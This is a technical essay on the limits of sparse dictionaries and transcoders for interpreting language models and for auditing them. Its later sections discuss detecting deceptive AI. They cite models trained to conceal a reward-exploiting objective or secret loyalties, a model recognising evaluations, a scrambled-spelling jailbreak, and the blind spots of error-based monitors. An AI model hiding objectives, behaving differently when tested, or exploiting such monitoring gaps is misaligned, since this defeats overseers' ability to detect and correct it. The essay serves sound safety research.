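This is a good exchange for simple features, because a ring of months in one plane is easier to understand than 77 separate atoms. A 20-dimensional chart is much harder to read, because we can't plot it and its coordinates are not unique. An ordinary atom has a definite direction, but we can rotate the axes of a group of atoms without changing any reconstruction. In a chart, we can also stretch and bend the axes, as long as the decoder compensates. We therefore can't use reconstruction accuracy to choose between sets of coordinates,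 and need evidence about what the model does with them. If the decoder is deep, the dictionary is itself a neural network that we would need to explain.

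## Does accurate reconstruction of activations explain the computation?

The theorems on widths and best k-term errors are about sets of points, but a model's computation is a function that maps one set to the next. That function can be complicated even when the sets are simple.

Suppose the activations at one layer are the points $t\,a$ for a single atom $a$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Let each of the next ten layers stretch this segment to twice its length and fold it in half, so that $t$ becomes $2t$ below one half and $2 - 2t$ above it. Two ReLU neurons per layer are enough. After ten layers, the output is a zigzag function of the original $t$ with 1,024 straight pieces. The atom $a$ reconstructs the activations perfectly at every layer, but nothing in the dictionary describes the folding. The computation is also sensitive to small errors, since changing the original $t$ by 0.001 can move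 the output from 0 to 1.

The size of an explanation depends on whether it follows the model's own steps. The model here uses 20 neurons, but a single layer of ReLU units that computed the final output directly from t would need at least 1,023, one for each corner of the zigzag.

### Transcoders and the layer's own neurons

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately. The MLP's output is already a weighted sum of fixed directions,

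$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron j and $w_j$ is the direction in which that neuron writes. A layer's own neurons are therefore a complete dictionary for its output, with no error and a known rule for every coefficient. The difficulty is again sparsity. In most current models nearly all of a layer's thousands of neurons contribute something on every token.

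SAEs do not solve this problem, because they describe activations but not the MLP computation between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE atom typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a computation from atom to atom produces unmanageably large circuits. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The lower bounds for sparse sums still apply to the set of MLP outputs, and the encoder also has to approximate the MLP's function. *Gemma Scope* reports that transcoders did worse than SAEs trained on the MLP's output at all six layers compared. One would expect this, since the SAE receives that output as its input and the transcoder has to compute it, although Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons disagree.

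An approximation can closely match a function's values without matching how its output responds to small changes in input. A staircase with steps of 0.01 stays within 0.005 of a straight line, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests this response directly by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how an output changes when the input changes slightly. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, an MLP with all but its most active neurons set to zero matched the full layer's Jacobian at least as well as a transcoder did.

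Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from atoms that were near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 published transcoders, such atoms made up a minority of the dictionary but about half of all activity in late layers. The remaining atoms matched the Jacobian poorly and varied more between training runs. They still had some use, since transcoders had atoms for many specific two-word phrases, while almost none of these phrases had a neuron. Good reconstruction therefore seems to combine atoms that follow the layer's computation with atoms that only describe its output well.

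Explaining a behaviour can take more neurons than dictionary nodes. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, where about 100 dictionary nodes explained most of the behaviour, but explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

### Replacement models and their error terms

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model. In their cross-layer transcoder, an atom reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

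$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\ \sum_i z_i^{\ell'}\, a_i^{\ell' \to \ell},$$

where $z_i^{\ell'}$ is the coefficient of atom i in layer ℓ′ and $a_i^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the direction in which it writes at layer ℓ. For an 18-layer research model, ten million atoms left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained with 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, 30 million atoms left 21.7% unexplained with 235 active.

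Replacing every MLP with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Small errors at each layer could also add up to a 50% failure rate. If each of the 17 replaced layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, only about half the answers would stay the same. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% for a full replacement model. By comparison, the GPT-4 loss figure quoted earlier, equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute, came from replacing activations at a single layer.

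To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the transcoder missed. The error term

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\,\ell}$$

is the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that the model uses to normalise its activations. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is no evidence that the dictionary is good, since a dictionary of random atoms would give the same exact match with larger error terms.

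With everything else frozen, each atom's input is a sum of contributions from earlier atoms, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. No arrows lead into an error term, so the explanation stops there.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines versions of two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Completeness is the share of incoming arrows, weighted by their influence on the output, that come from explained nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence from input to output that travels only along explained paths. If a fraction $c$ of every node's input is explained, then about $c^s$ of the influence carried by paths of $s$ steps is explained at every step. This formula comes close to the scores that Ameisen and colleagues report for one prompt, although the path lengths come from a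 different prompt.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness c | Average steps s | $c^s$ | Reported replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders leave almost the same share of each step unexplained, and the cross-layer version does better mainly because its paths are shorter. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores than earlier work, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70–80% of the variance explained. The models and prompts differ from those used earlier, so the scores do not show how much the method itself has improved.

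Shorter paths can also misrepresent the model. Given a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen atoms, while the cross-layer version showed only atoms in layer 1. The shorter version is convenient if the model merely repeats the same information, but it hides any computation in between. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a short study on the forum LessWrong, tested a toy model with known logical steps and found that cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps. The output stayed correct, but the intermediate steps were skipped, much as the single layer of 1,023 units skipped the folding. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because every intermediate step needs active atoms of its own, so skipping one can reduce the number of active atoms.

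People read only a reduced version of these graphs. In one example, the default settings left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a 236-node version reached 0.87. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes, and in about half the poems they found atoms for the planned word before the line began. In the rest, either the model had not planned ahead or the dictionary had no atom for the word, and the graphs could not show which.

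### Small errors over many layers

Suppose reconstructions replace the activations at each of thirty layers with a relative error of 10%, which leaves only 1% of the squared length unexplained. Suppose also that activations keep the same length and that later layers pass errors on without amplifying them. Independent errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the total error is √30 × 10%, or about 55% of the activation's length. If the errors all point the same way, their lengths add, and the total is 300%.

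Real layers can shrink or amplify errors. Let the gain $G_\ell$ be the largest factor by which layer ℓ can increase the distance between two activations, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the new error introduced there. The total error after layer ℓ is then at most $G_\ell$ times the total before it, plus $\delta_\ell$. Applying this through all L layers gives

$$\text{final error} \;\le\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \delta_\ell \prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L} G_j .$$

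Each layer multiplies the errors from earlier layers by its gain, which makes them grow or shrink. The table shows the effect for thirty layers that each introduce a 10% error, assuming all layers have the same gain.

| Factor per layer | Total if errors are independent | Total if errors align |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 300% |
| 1.1 | 380% | 1,645% |

Even with independent errors and no amplification, keeping the total error to 10% would require cutting the unexplained share at each layer from 1% to 0.03%. At the rate for tangent flats in 20 dimensions, this would take 24 million times as many atoms.

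In this bound, $\delta_\ell$ must be the error on the activations the replaced model produces, which already contain the errors of earlier layers. Published figures usually come from the original model's activations. We can use those figures in the bound if we also use the gains of the replacement layers, but a TopK or JumpReLU layer has no finite gain because its output can jump. Published reconstruction errors alone therefore imply no bound on the final error.

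Errors may build up more slowly than this in practice. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so a transcoder's error is a fraction of one contribution, not of the whole stream. If the contributions and their errors are all independent, the total contribution grows at the same rate as the total error, and the relative error stays at 10%. Cross-layer atoms make independence less plausible, because one wrong coefficient affects every layer the atom writes to.

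Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the research model and to its local replacement, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. This error is much larger than the 11.5% error in reconstructing the MLP outputs, and it grew substantially over further layers. As dictionaries grew, the direction of the effects became slightly less accurate and their size became much less accurate, perhaps because the replacement leaves out the normalisation. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activations better without responding to changes more like the model does.

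Other tests by the same team were more encouraging. Over 20 prompts, one atom's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first atom from the real model. However, their intervention method nearly guarantees that the direct effects agree with the graph, so only the indirect effects really test it.

### Errors that change the prediction

Squared error ignores the model's uneven sensitivity to different directions. Zaher and colleagues describe a measure of distance that accounts for this, the pullback metric. Let π be the vector of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. It computes them from scores called logits, and J is the matrix that gives the change in the logits for a small change in the activation x. The metric is

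$$G(x) = J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}\big)J .$$

For a small error e, the change in the prediction is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G(x)\, e ,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two are identical.

With two possible tokens, one of which has probability p, an error that shifts the difference between their logits by 0.2 gives a divergence of about ½ p(1 − p) × 0.04. That is 0.005 when p is 0.5 and 0.0002 when p is 0.99, about 25 times smaller. An error that raises both logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

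The direction of an error can matter even more. Suppose the prediction depends equally on 100 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and not at all on the rest. An error entirely within those 100 does 23 times as much damage as a typical random error of the same length, and an error entirely outside them does none. If the same 100 dimensions mattered for every activation, a dictionary could ignore the others, and the lower bounds for arbitrary activations would fall almost to zero at k = 50. But G depends on x, so the important directions can change from token to token and together span the whole space.

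Zaher and colleagues did not compute the metric in their experiments. Their definition is also incomplete, because it covers only the prediction at the activation's own token, and the activation can affect predictions at later tokens through attention.

Experiments suggest that SAE errors lie in relatively harmful directions. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that substituting SAE reconstructions damaged a model's predictions several times as much as adding random errors of the same length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed this but questioned the comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point anywhere. When the random errors pointed towards another real activation, or towards an artificial one with similar statistics, their effect was generally closer to that of SAE errors.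 The gap nearly disappeared at layer 6, but the results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues summarise the follow-up work more strongly, as showing that the effect disappears.

The correction changes the explanation more than the practical conclusion. SAE errors may be no worse than other errors in directions that the model uses, but the model is sensitive to errors in those directions. Estimating the damage from squared error as if the errors were random noise would therefore underestimate it.

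The loss after substitution can mislead too, since it measures only how well the model predicts the text. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that removes parts of the activation considered irrelevant to the correct prediction. With 64 active atoms, its reconstruction error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, yet the model predicted the next token better than with its original activations. Its predictions also diverged from the original ones about 4.5 times as much as with the TopK SAE. *ScopeSAE* attributes this divergence to sharper predictions, not poor reconstruction. But removing parts that had no influence on the output could not have increased the divergence. The removed parts did influence the model, apparently by making it less accurate, so a complete account of the computation has to include them.

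### How the model decides where to look

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it, but the graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the correct year for the end of the Second World War from a list, the graph traced the letter B to the correct option but did not show how the model knew that it was correct. The team found many prompts on which this omission made the graphs essentially useless. Their main intervention experiments also kept attention frozen, so those experiments could not detect mistakes about attention.

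Dictionaries do not fit attention easily, because its rule involves two activations at once. The score that determines how strongly token t attends to token s has the form

$$x_t^{\top} M\, x_s$$

for a fixed matrix M. If each activation is a sum of 50 atoms, the score is a sum of 2,500 terms, one for each pair. A dictionary of a million atoms has 10¹² possible pairs for every attention head, the unit that computes one such pattern. Errors in both activations affect the score, and the model then exponentiates it. If scores can reach 20, a relative error of 10% in each activation could shift a score by up to 4.2, which multiplies the odds of attending to one token over another by 67.

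Besides attention, the graphs omit inactive atoms, even though a behaviour may depend on an atom being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a familiar name suppresses the atoms for "can't answer", so explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why these atoms were inactive. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas completeness at the level of function requires a rule that works for every input. Fixed connections between atoms would be a natural starting point for such a rule, but in the research model, even many of the strongest positive connections joined atoms that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. This makes it hard to tell which connections the model uses.

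An alternative is to decompose the weights themselves, which handles attention and MLPs in the same way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta ,$$

where each term reads from one direction and writes to another, and Δ is whatever the sum leaves out. Unlike the error terms in an attribution graph, Δ is the same for every input. The terms always add up to the model's weights, so completeness is again automatic and the challenge is to need only a few terms on each input. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieve. They also found that attention computations often spread over several heads, which a separate analysis of each head would miss. Nobody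 has yet shown that the method works on models of commercial size.

### Could the missing part be irrelevant?

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer the best evidence that some of the error may not matter. When they kept only the most active neurons, the reconstruction was very poor, with an unexplained share above 100%. They then trained one linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the predictions diverged less from the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the unexplained share remained much higher. Further corrections reduced the unexplained share without improving the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction.

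We can test whether a dictionary's reconstruction errors matter to the computation by swapping them between prompts. If the error is irrelevant noise, replacing it with the error from a similar prompt should make no difference. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study on LessWrong, did this in Gemma 2 2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Errors taken from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model towards the wrong verb form, so they seem to carry information about the subject. Removing errors in the residual stream was also much more destructive than removing those in MLP and attention outputs.

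Removing an error is less conclusive than swapping it, because the reconstruction alone may be unlike any activation the later layers normally receive. A reader of the study suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the damage might come from distortions introduced by the SAE rather than from missing features.

Average scores can be misleading in either kind of test. The same study measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb a circuit of about 1,000 nodes could reproduce. The score is unstable on prompts where the model itself is unsure, and removing those prompts lowered the average from 83% to 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half.

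A stricter test would search for the most harmful way of removing the errors. Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition this way, requiring the output to be preserved when an adversary removes any combination of supposedly unnecessary components, wholly or in part. For a dictionary's errors, the adversary would choose which layers to remove them from, since errors at two layers may cancel when both are present and do damage when only one is. Thirty layers allow about a billion combinations even without partial removal, so the search would have to use gradients instead of trying them all.

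The choice of prompts matters as much as the method. If an error changes the model's behaviour on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Dictionaries also tend to reconstruct activations worst on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

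## What can an audit based on an incomplete dictionary establish?

How well an incomplete dictionary supports an audit depends on which of three statements the auditors make:

1. **Inventory.** They have listed every feature in the model, checked each one, and found none dangerous.
2. **Guarantee.** They have proved that the model never behaves in a certain way on a stated set of inputs.
3. **Detection.** If the model had a serious problem, they would probably have found it.

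A single missing feature can invalidate an inventory of a model's features. A guarantee can still hold when features are missing, provided auditors can bound their combined effect. Detecting a problem requires even less, because the problem may leave several traces and auditors need to notice only one.

### Who has hoped for what

Interpretability researchers call the hope of listing every feature in a model "enumerative safety". It comes from Anthropic's early work on superposition, in which Elhage and colleagues argued for such a list but admitted that nobody knew how to show that a model would never "deliberately deceive".

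In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, mostly hopes that interpretability will detect problems. He describes a future "brain scan" with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including deception and power-seeking, and gives Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he also suggests that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and could help set bounds on a model's possible errors. Both would require something close to a guarantee. He acknowledges that although Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would make the list about 3% complete at best.

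*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a model's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research will not produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, with interpretability or any other method. He once thought interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards. By "highly reliable", he suggests roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He objects that auditors who find no deceptive circuit can't tell whether they simply missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer expects interpretability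 to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

Nanda is less sure of this than his title suggests. He calls it a forecast about research, which is hard to predict, and he excludes what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He also thinks interpretability remains useful as one safeguard among several, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how reliable detection can become.

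### Rare features and average error

Nanda's question about percentages has no good answer in terms of the unexplained share, because an average over tokens gives almost no weight to rare events. Suppose that a feature is active on one token in a million and carries 5% of the squared length of those activations. If the dictionary lacks it, the average unexplained share rises by

$$10^{-6} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

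This effect would be too small to detect in practice. If the unexplained share typically varies by 10 percentage points from token to token, random variation in the average is larger than the effect until the sample contains trillions of tokens. The sample would need about 16 trillion tokens for the effect to be twice the standard error.

One could try to rule out such a feature by making the average error small enough. But that would mean reducing the error from 10% to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 21 halvings. At the rate for tangent flats, a dictionary for a set with 20 intrinsic dimensions would have to grow by a factor of roughly 10³¹.

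Recording the worst token instead of the average is better, but the sample must still contain the rare event. Engels and colleagues tested their predictions of SAE error on about 97,000 activations. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would have a 9% chance of appearing in that sample. When an event never occurs in n independent samples, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no such event in 16 billion tokens, the amount used to train some Gemma Scope dictionaries, would therefore limit its rate to about two in ten billion. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could still encounter the event nearly 200 times daily. Even this limit assumes that the service's users write the same kind of text as in the sample, which is a poor assumption if some of them are looking for weaknesses.

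Under the allocation model, the features missing from an inventory are mostly rare ones, which are where an auditor would look for a backdoor or an unusual form of misbehaviour. Examining 34 million atoms for one minute each would take a person about 280 working years. AI systems can write the descriptions, and Nanda imagines future AI researchers inspecting every atom in detail. But the dictionary has almost 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs of atoms, and a combination may be harmful even if each atom in it is harmless. A commenter on Nanda's post raises a similar worry about what might emerge "from combining many things that individually make sense".

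### A list that is complete from the start

Using the model's own neurons would remove one difficulty, because every neuron in every MLP layer can be listed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers assumed. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model in which each token uses only some of the MLP neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Research agents (AI systems that run experiments) then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do.

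Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also removed neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. Where neurons fire strongly, this undid 73% of the damage the team considered restorable. So although the list of neurons is complete, their descriptions aren't, and the missing 27% could include rare roles. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role connected with tornadoes.

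The agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Searching for such inputs can find rare activations that random sampling would almost never include, but it doesn't guarantee finding them all.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, an inventory is a more reasonable aim than the results on SAEs suggest. But understanding most neurons would not complete the inventory. Even if researchers understood 99% of the neurons in a model with ten million, 100,000 would remain unexplained. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work by Tigges and colleagues but returns to the original reason for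 interpretability, which was that models behave unexpectedly outside their training data.

### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee needs a limit on the error at the worst input and a limit on what that error can do to the model's output. In an invented example, let a model refuse a request when a score s is positive and comply when it is negative. Suppose that auditors have proved two things for every harmful request in some set:

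- With the reconstruction in place of the activation, the score is at least 2. This is the margin.
- Restoring the true activation changes the score by at most 10 times the relative error ε. This is the gain.

The true score then satisfies

$$s(x) \;\ge\; 2 - 10\,\varepsilon .$$

It must be positive if ε is below 0.2, meaning that the dictionary leaves less than 4% of the squared length unexplained on every request in the set.

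| Unexplained share ε² | Relative error ε | Largest change in the score | Lowest possible true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 11.5% | 0.34 | 3.4 | −1.4 |
| 33% | 0.57 | 5.7 | −3.7 |

The last two rows use average errors reported earlier, for the cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer research model and for a million-atom dictionary under the GPT-4 scaling law. A guarantee requires the worst-case error, which is larger. A negative number in the last column means the proof fails, although the model may still refuse every time. If the GPT-4 law held at every dictionary size, its floor of 19% at k = 50 would keep ε above 0.43, and no dictionary of this kind would be accurate enough for this margin and gain.

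The gain of 10 is also optimistic. If each of thirty layers has a largest gain of 1.5, the product is about 190,000, and ε would have to be below 0.00001. Real errors rarely grow by the maximum at every layer, so a more careful analysis should allow a larger ε, but it requires some knowledge of how the layers work.

Even with a good limit on ε, the auditors would have to prove the margin of 2. They can't do this by trying every prompt, because Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows some 10⁵⁴ prompts of ten tokens. They need an argument that covers many prompts at once, and an explanation of the mechanism could help them find one.

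Gross and colleagues tested this on small attention-only transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run them all to find the exact accuracy. They wanted to prove a lower bound close to that accuracy with far less computation. They wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding of the model, and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding and generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

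The main obstacle was the accumulation of what the paper calls structureless errors. Parts of the weights looked like noise. The proof could not establish that their effects cancelled, so its bound had to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction. Suppose a hundred such parts each raise or lower a score by 0.05. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 0.5, and it lowers the score by more than 2 only about once in 30,000 cases. In the worst case, all hundred parts lower the score, for a total of 5. With a margin of 2, the model is nearly always right, but a proof based on the worst case fails.

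An SAE's reconstruction error causes the same problem. Auditors could usually get a much better figure by assuming that the error's effects are independent and accepting a probability instead of a proof. But that assumption is hard to justify for a trained model, because training can coordinate parts that look unrelated, and someone searching for a harmful prompt is looking for cases where the effects reinforce each other.

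### Running only the part that people understand

A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deceptive circuit hidden in the rest. Auditors would then no longer need a bound on the residual's effect, because the residual would be gone. They would still have to check the part that was kept, but their inventory would describe the system in use.

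Others in the discussion doubt that this is practical. One knows of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of the small parts of a model it tries to explain. Results from current replacement models are consistent with this doubt. The one for the 18-layer research model changed the most likely next token on half the test prompts.

Another objection is that people could run a model on reconstructions alone, without any residual, and still not know everything that passes between its layers. A description of an atom usually gives the kind of text on which it fires, but later layers also receive the exact values of the coefficients. Naming 50 atoms out of a million takes at most about 790 bits. If later layers can distinguish 256 levels of each coefficient, the values add another 400 bits, about a third of the total, which a list of labelled atoms leaves out.

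### Finding a problem with a partial dictionary

Detection is possible with a dictionary that would be useless for an inventory. Suppose that a problem involves five features and that the dictionary has a 30% chance of containing an atom for each, independently of the others. It contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%,$$

but all five with a probability of only 0.2%. In practice, related features probably tend to be present or absent together, which lowers the first figure. An atom also helps only if an auditor notices it and works out what it means. Even so, a single useful atom can tell auditors where to run other tests.

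Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it; they could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

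This is good evidence that an incomplete dictionary can contribute to a successful audit. It doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the planted flaws. Amodei is similarly cautious about an exercise of this kind, reporting that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

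*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on a larger set of problems, using 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Some tools based on the models' internals helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts. Several tools that worked well when tested alone didn't improve the agent's results. A dictionary may therefore contain useful evidence that an investigator doesn't recognise or pursue.

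For detecting known problems, a linear probe often works better than a dictionary. Researchers train a probe by collecting labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finding a direction w in activation space that separates them. DeepMind's 2025 study *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE atoms for detecting harmful intent. The probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Probes limited to one atom failed, and those that used about 20 atoms did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", calling them simple and boring but effective.

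The arithmetic of reconstruction suggests one reason. Writing e for the unexplained part of the activation, a probe's score is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e .$$

A probe trained on the raw activation can use both terms, whereas one trained on the atoms loses the second. But training a probe requires labeled examples of the problem. A dictionary needs no labels, so auditors can use it to search for problems they haven't thought of. In the hidden-objective audit, the teams did not know what they were looking for, so they would not have had a ready-made probe.

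Once a dictionary or any other tool has suggested a hypothesis, simple methods may be enough to test it. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model sometimes recognised that it was in an evaluation, which made its good behaviour there less convincing. Researchers suppressed this awareness by steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations or subtracting it), then retested the model's behaviour. Nanda says simple steering did better here than more complex methods. The test required a useful direction for one concept but no explanation of the rest of the activation.

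### How reliable a clean audit can be

Successful detections don't show how often auditors miss a problem. Estimating that requires planting many problems and counting how many the auditors find. Even if they find every one, the number planted limits how low a miss rate they can claim.

| Planted problems, all found | Detection rate they can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
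| 14 | at least 81% |
| 299 | at least 99% |
| 2,995 | at least 99.9% |

To meet Nanda's 99.9% standard, auditors would therefore have to find about 3,000 different planted problems without a miss. The success of three teams out of four is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all four investigated the same problem. Their results provide some information about variation between teams but very little about variation between problems.

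Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. *AuditBench* reports that success depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into a model. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A detection rate for one planting method may therefore not hold for another, and nobody knows which method best resembles how problems arise in ordinary training.

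A clean result can still be valuable. Suppose that auditors think a model has a 10% chance of having some serious problem, and that their methods would find it 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the problem exists falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

A second method with the same detection rate lowers this to 0.4% if the two miss problems independently, but adds nothing if they always miss the same ones. This is why Nanda values interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal" alongside behavioural tests. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations are unlikely to be very independent, since larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

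### Watching what the dictionary leaves out

Auditors can measure the unexplained part of any activation exactly by subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction, even if they don't know what that part represents. A monitor could compute the length of this remainder and raise an alarm when it is unusually large. This might work on inputs like the disguised request for password-stealing software, whose scrambled words appeared almost entirely as error terms in the attribution graph.

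A missing feature is harder to notice when it contributes little to the activation, such as one that carries 5% of the activation on one token in a million. If the unexplained share is otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off on about one ordinary token in 740. The missing feature raises the unexplained share by only half a standard deviation, so the alarm would catch it on about 0.6% of the tokens where it appears. The alarm would be false more than 200,000 times for every time it was correct.

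A monitor would do better if it predicted how much error to expect on each token. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation explains between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the SAE error. The token's identity is a weaker predictor, so the activation contains information about the error that the token alone does not. If a monitor could remove 90% of the normal variation in this way, the same feature would stand out by 1.6 standard deviations, and the alarm would catch it about 8% of the time at the same rate of false alarms. This is a large improvement, but there would still be about 17,000 false alarms for each correct one.

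The prediction works less well in the first few and last few layers, and Engels and colleagues also found that errors are harder to predict for wider and sparser dictionaries. This kind of monitor might therefore lose some of its advantage as dictionaries grow, although the errors would be smaller.

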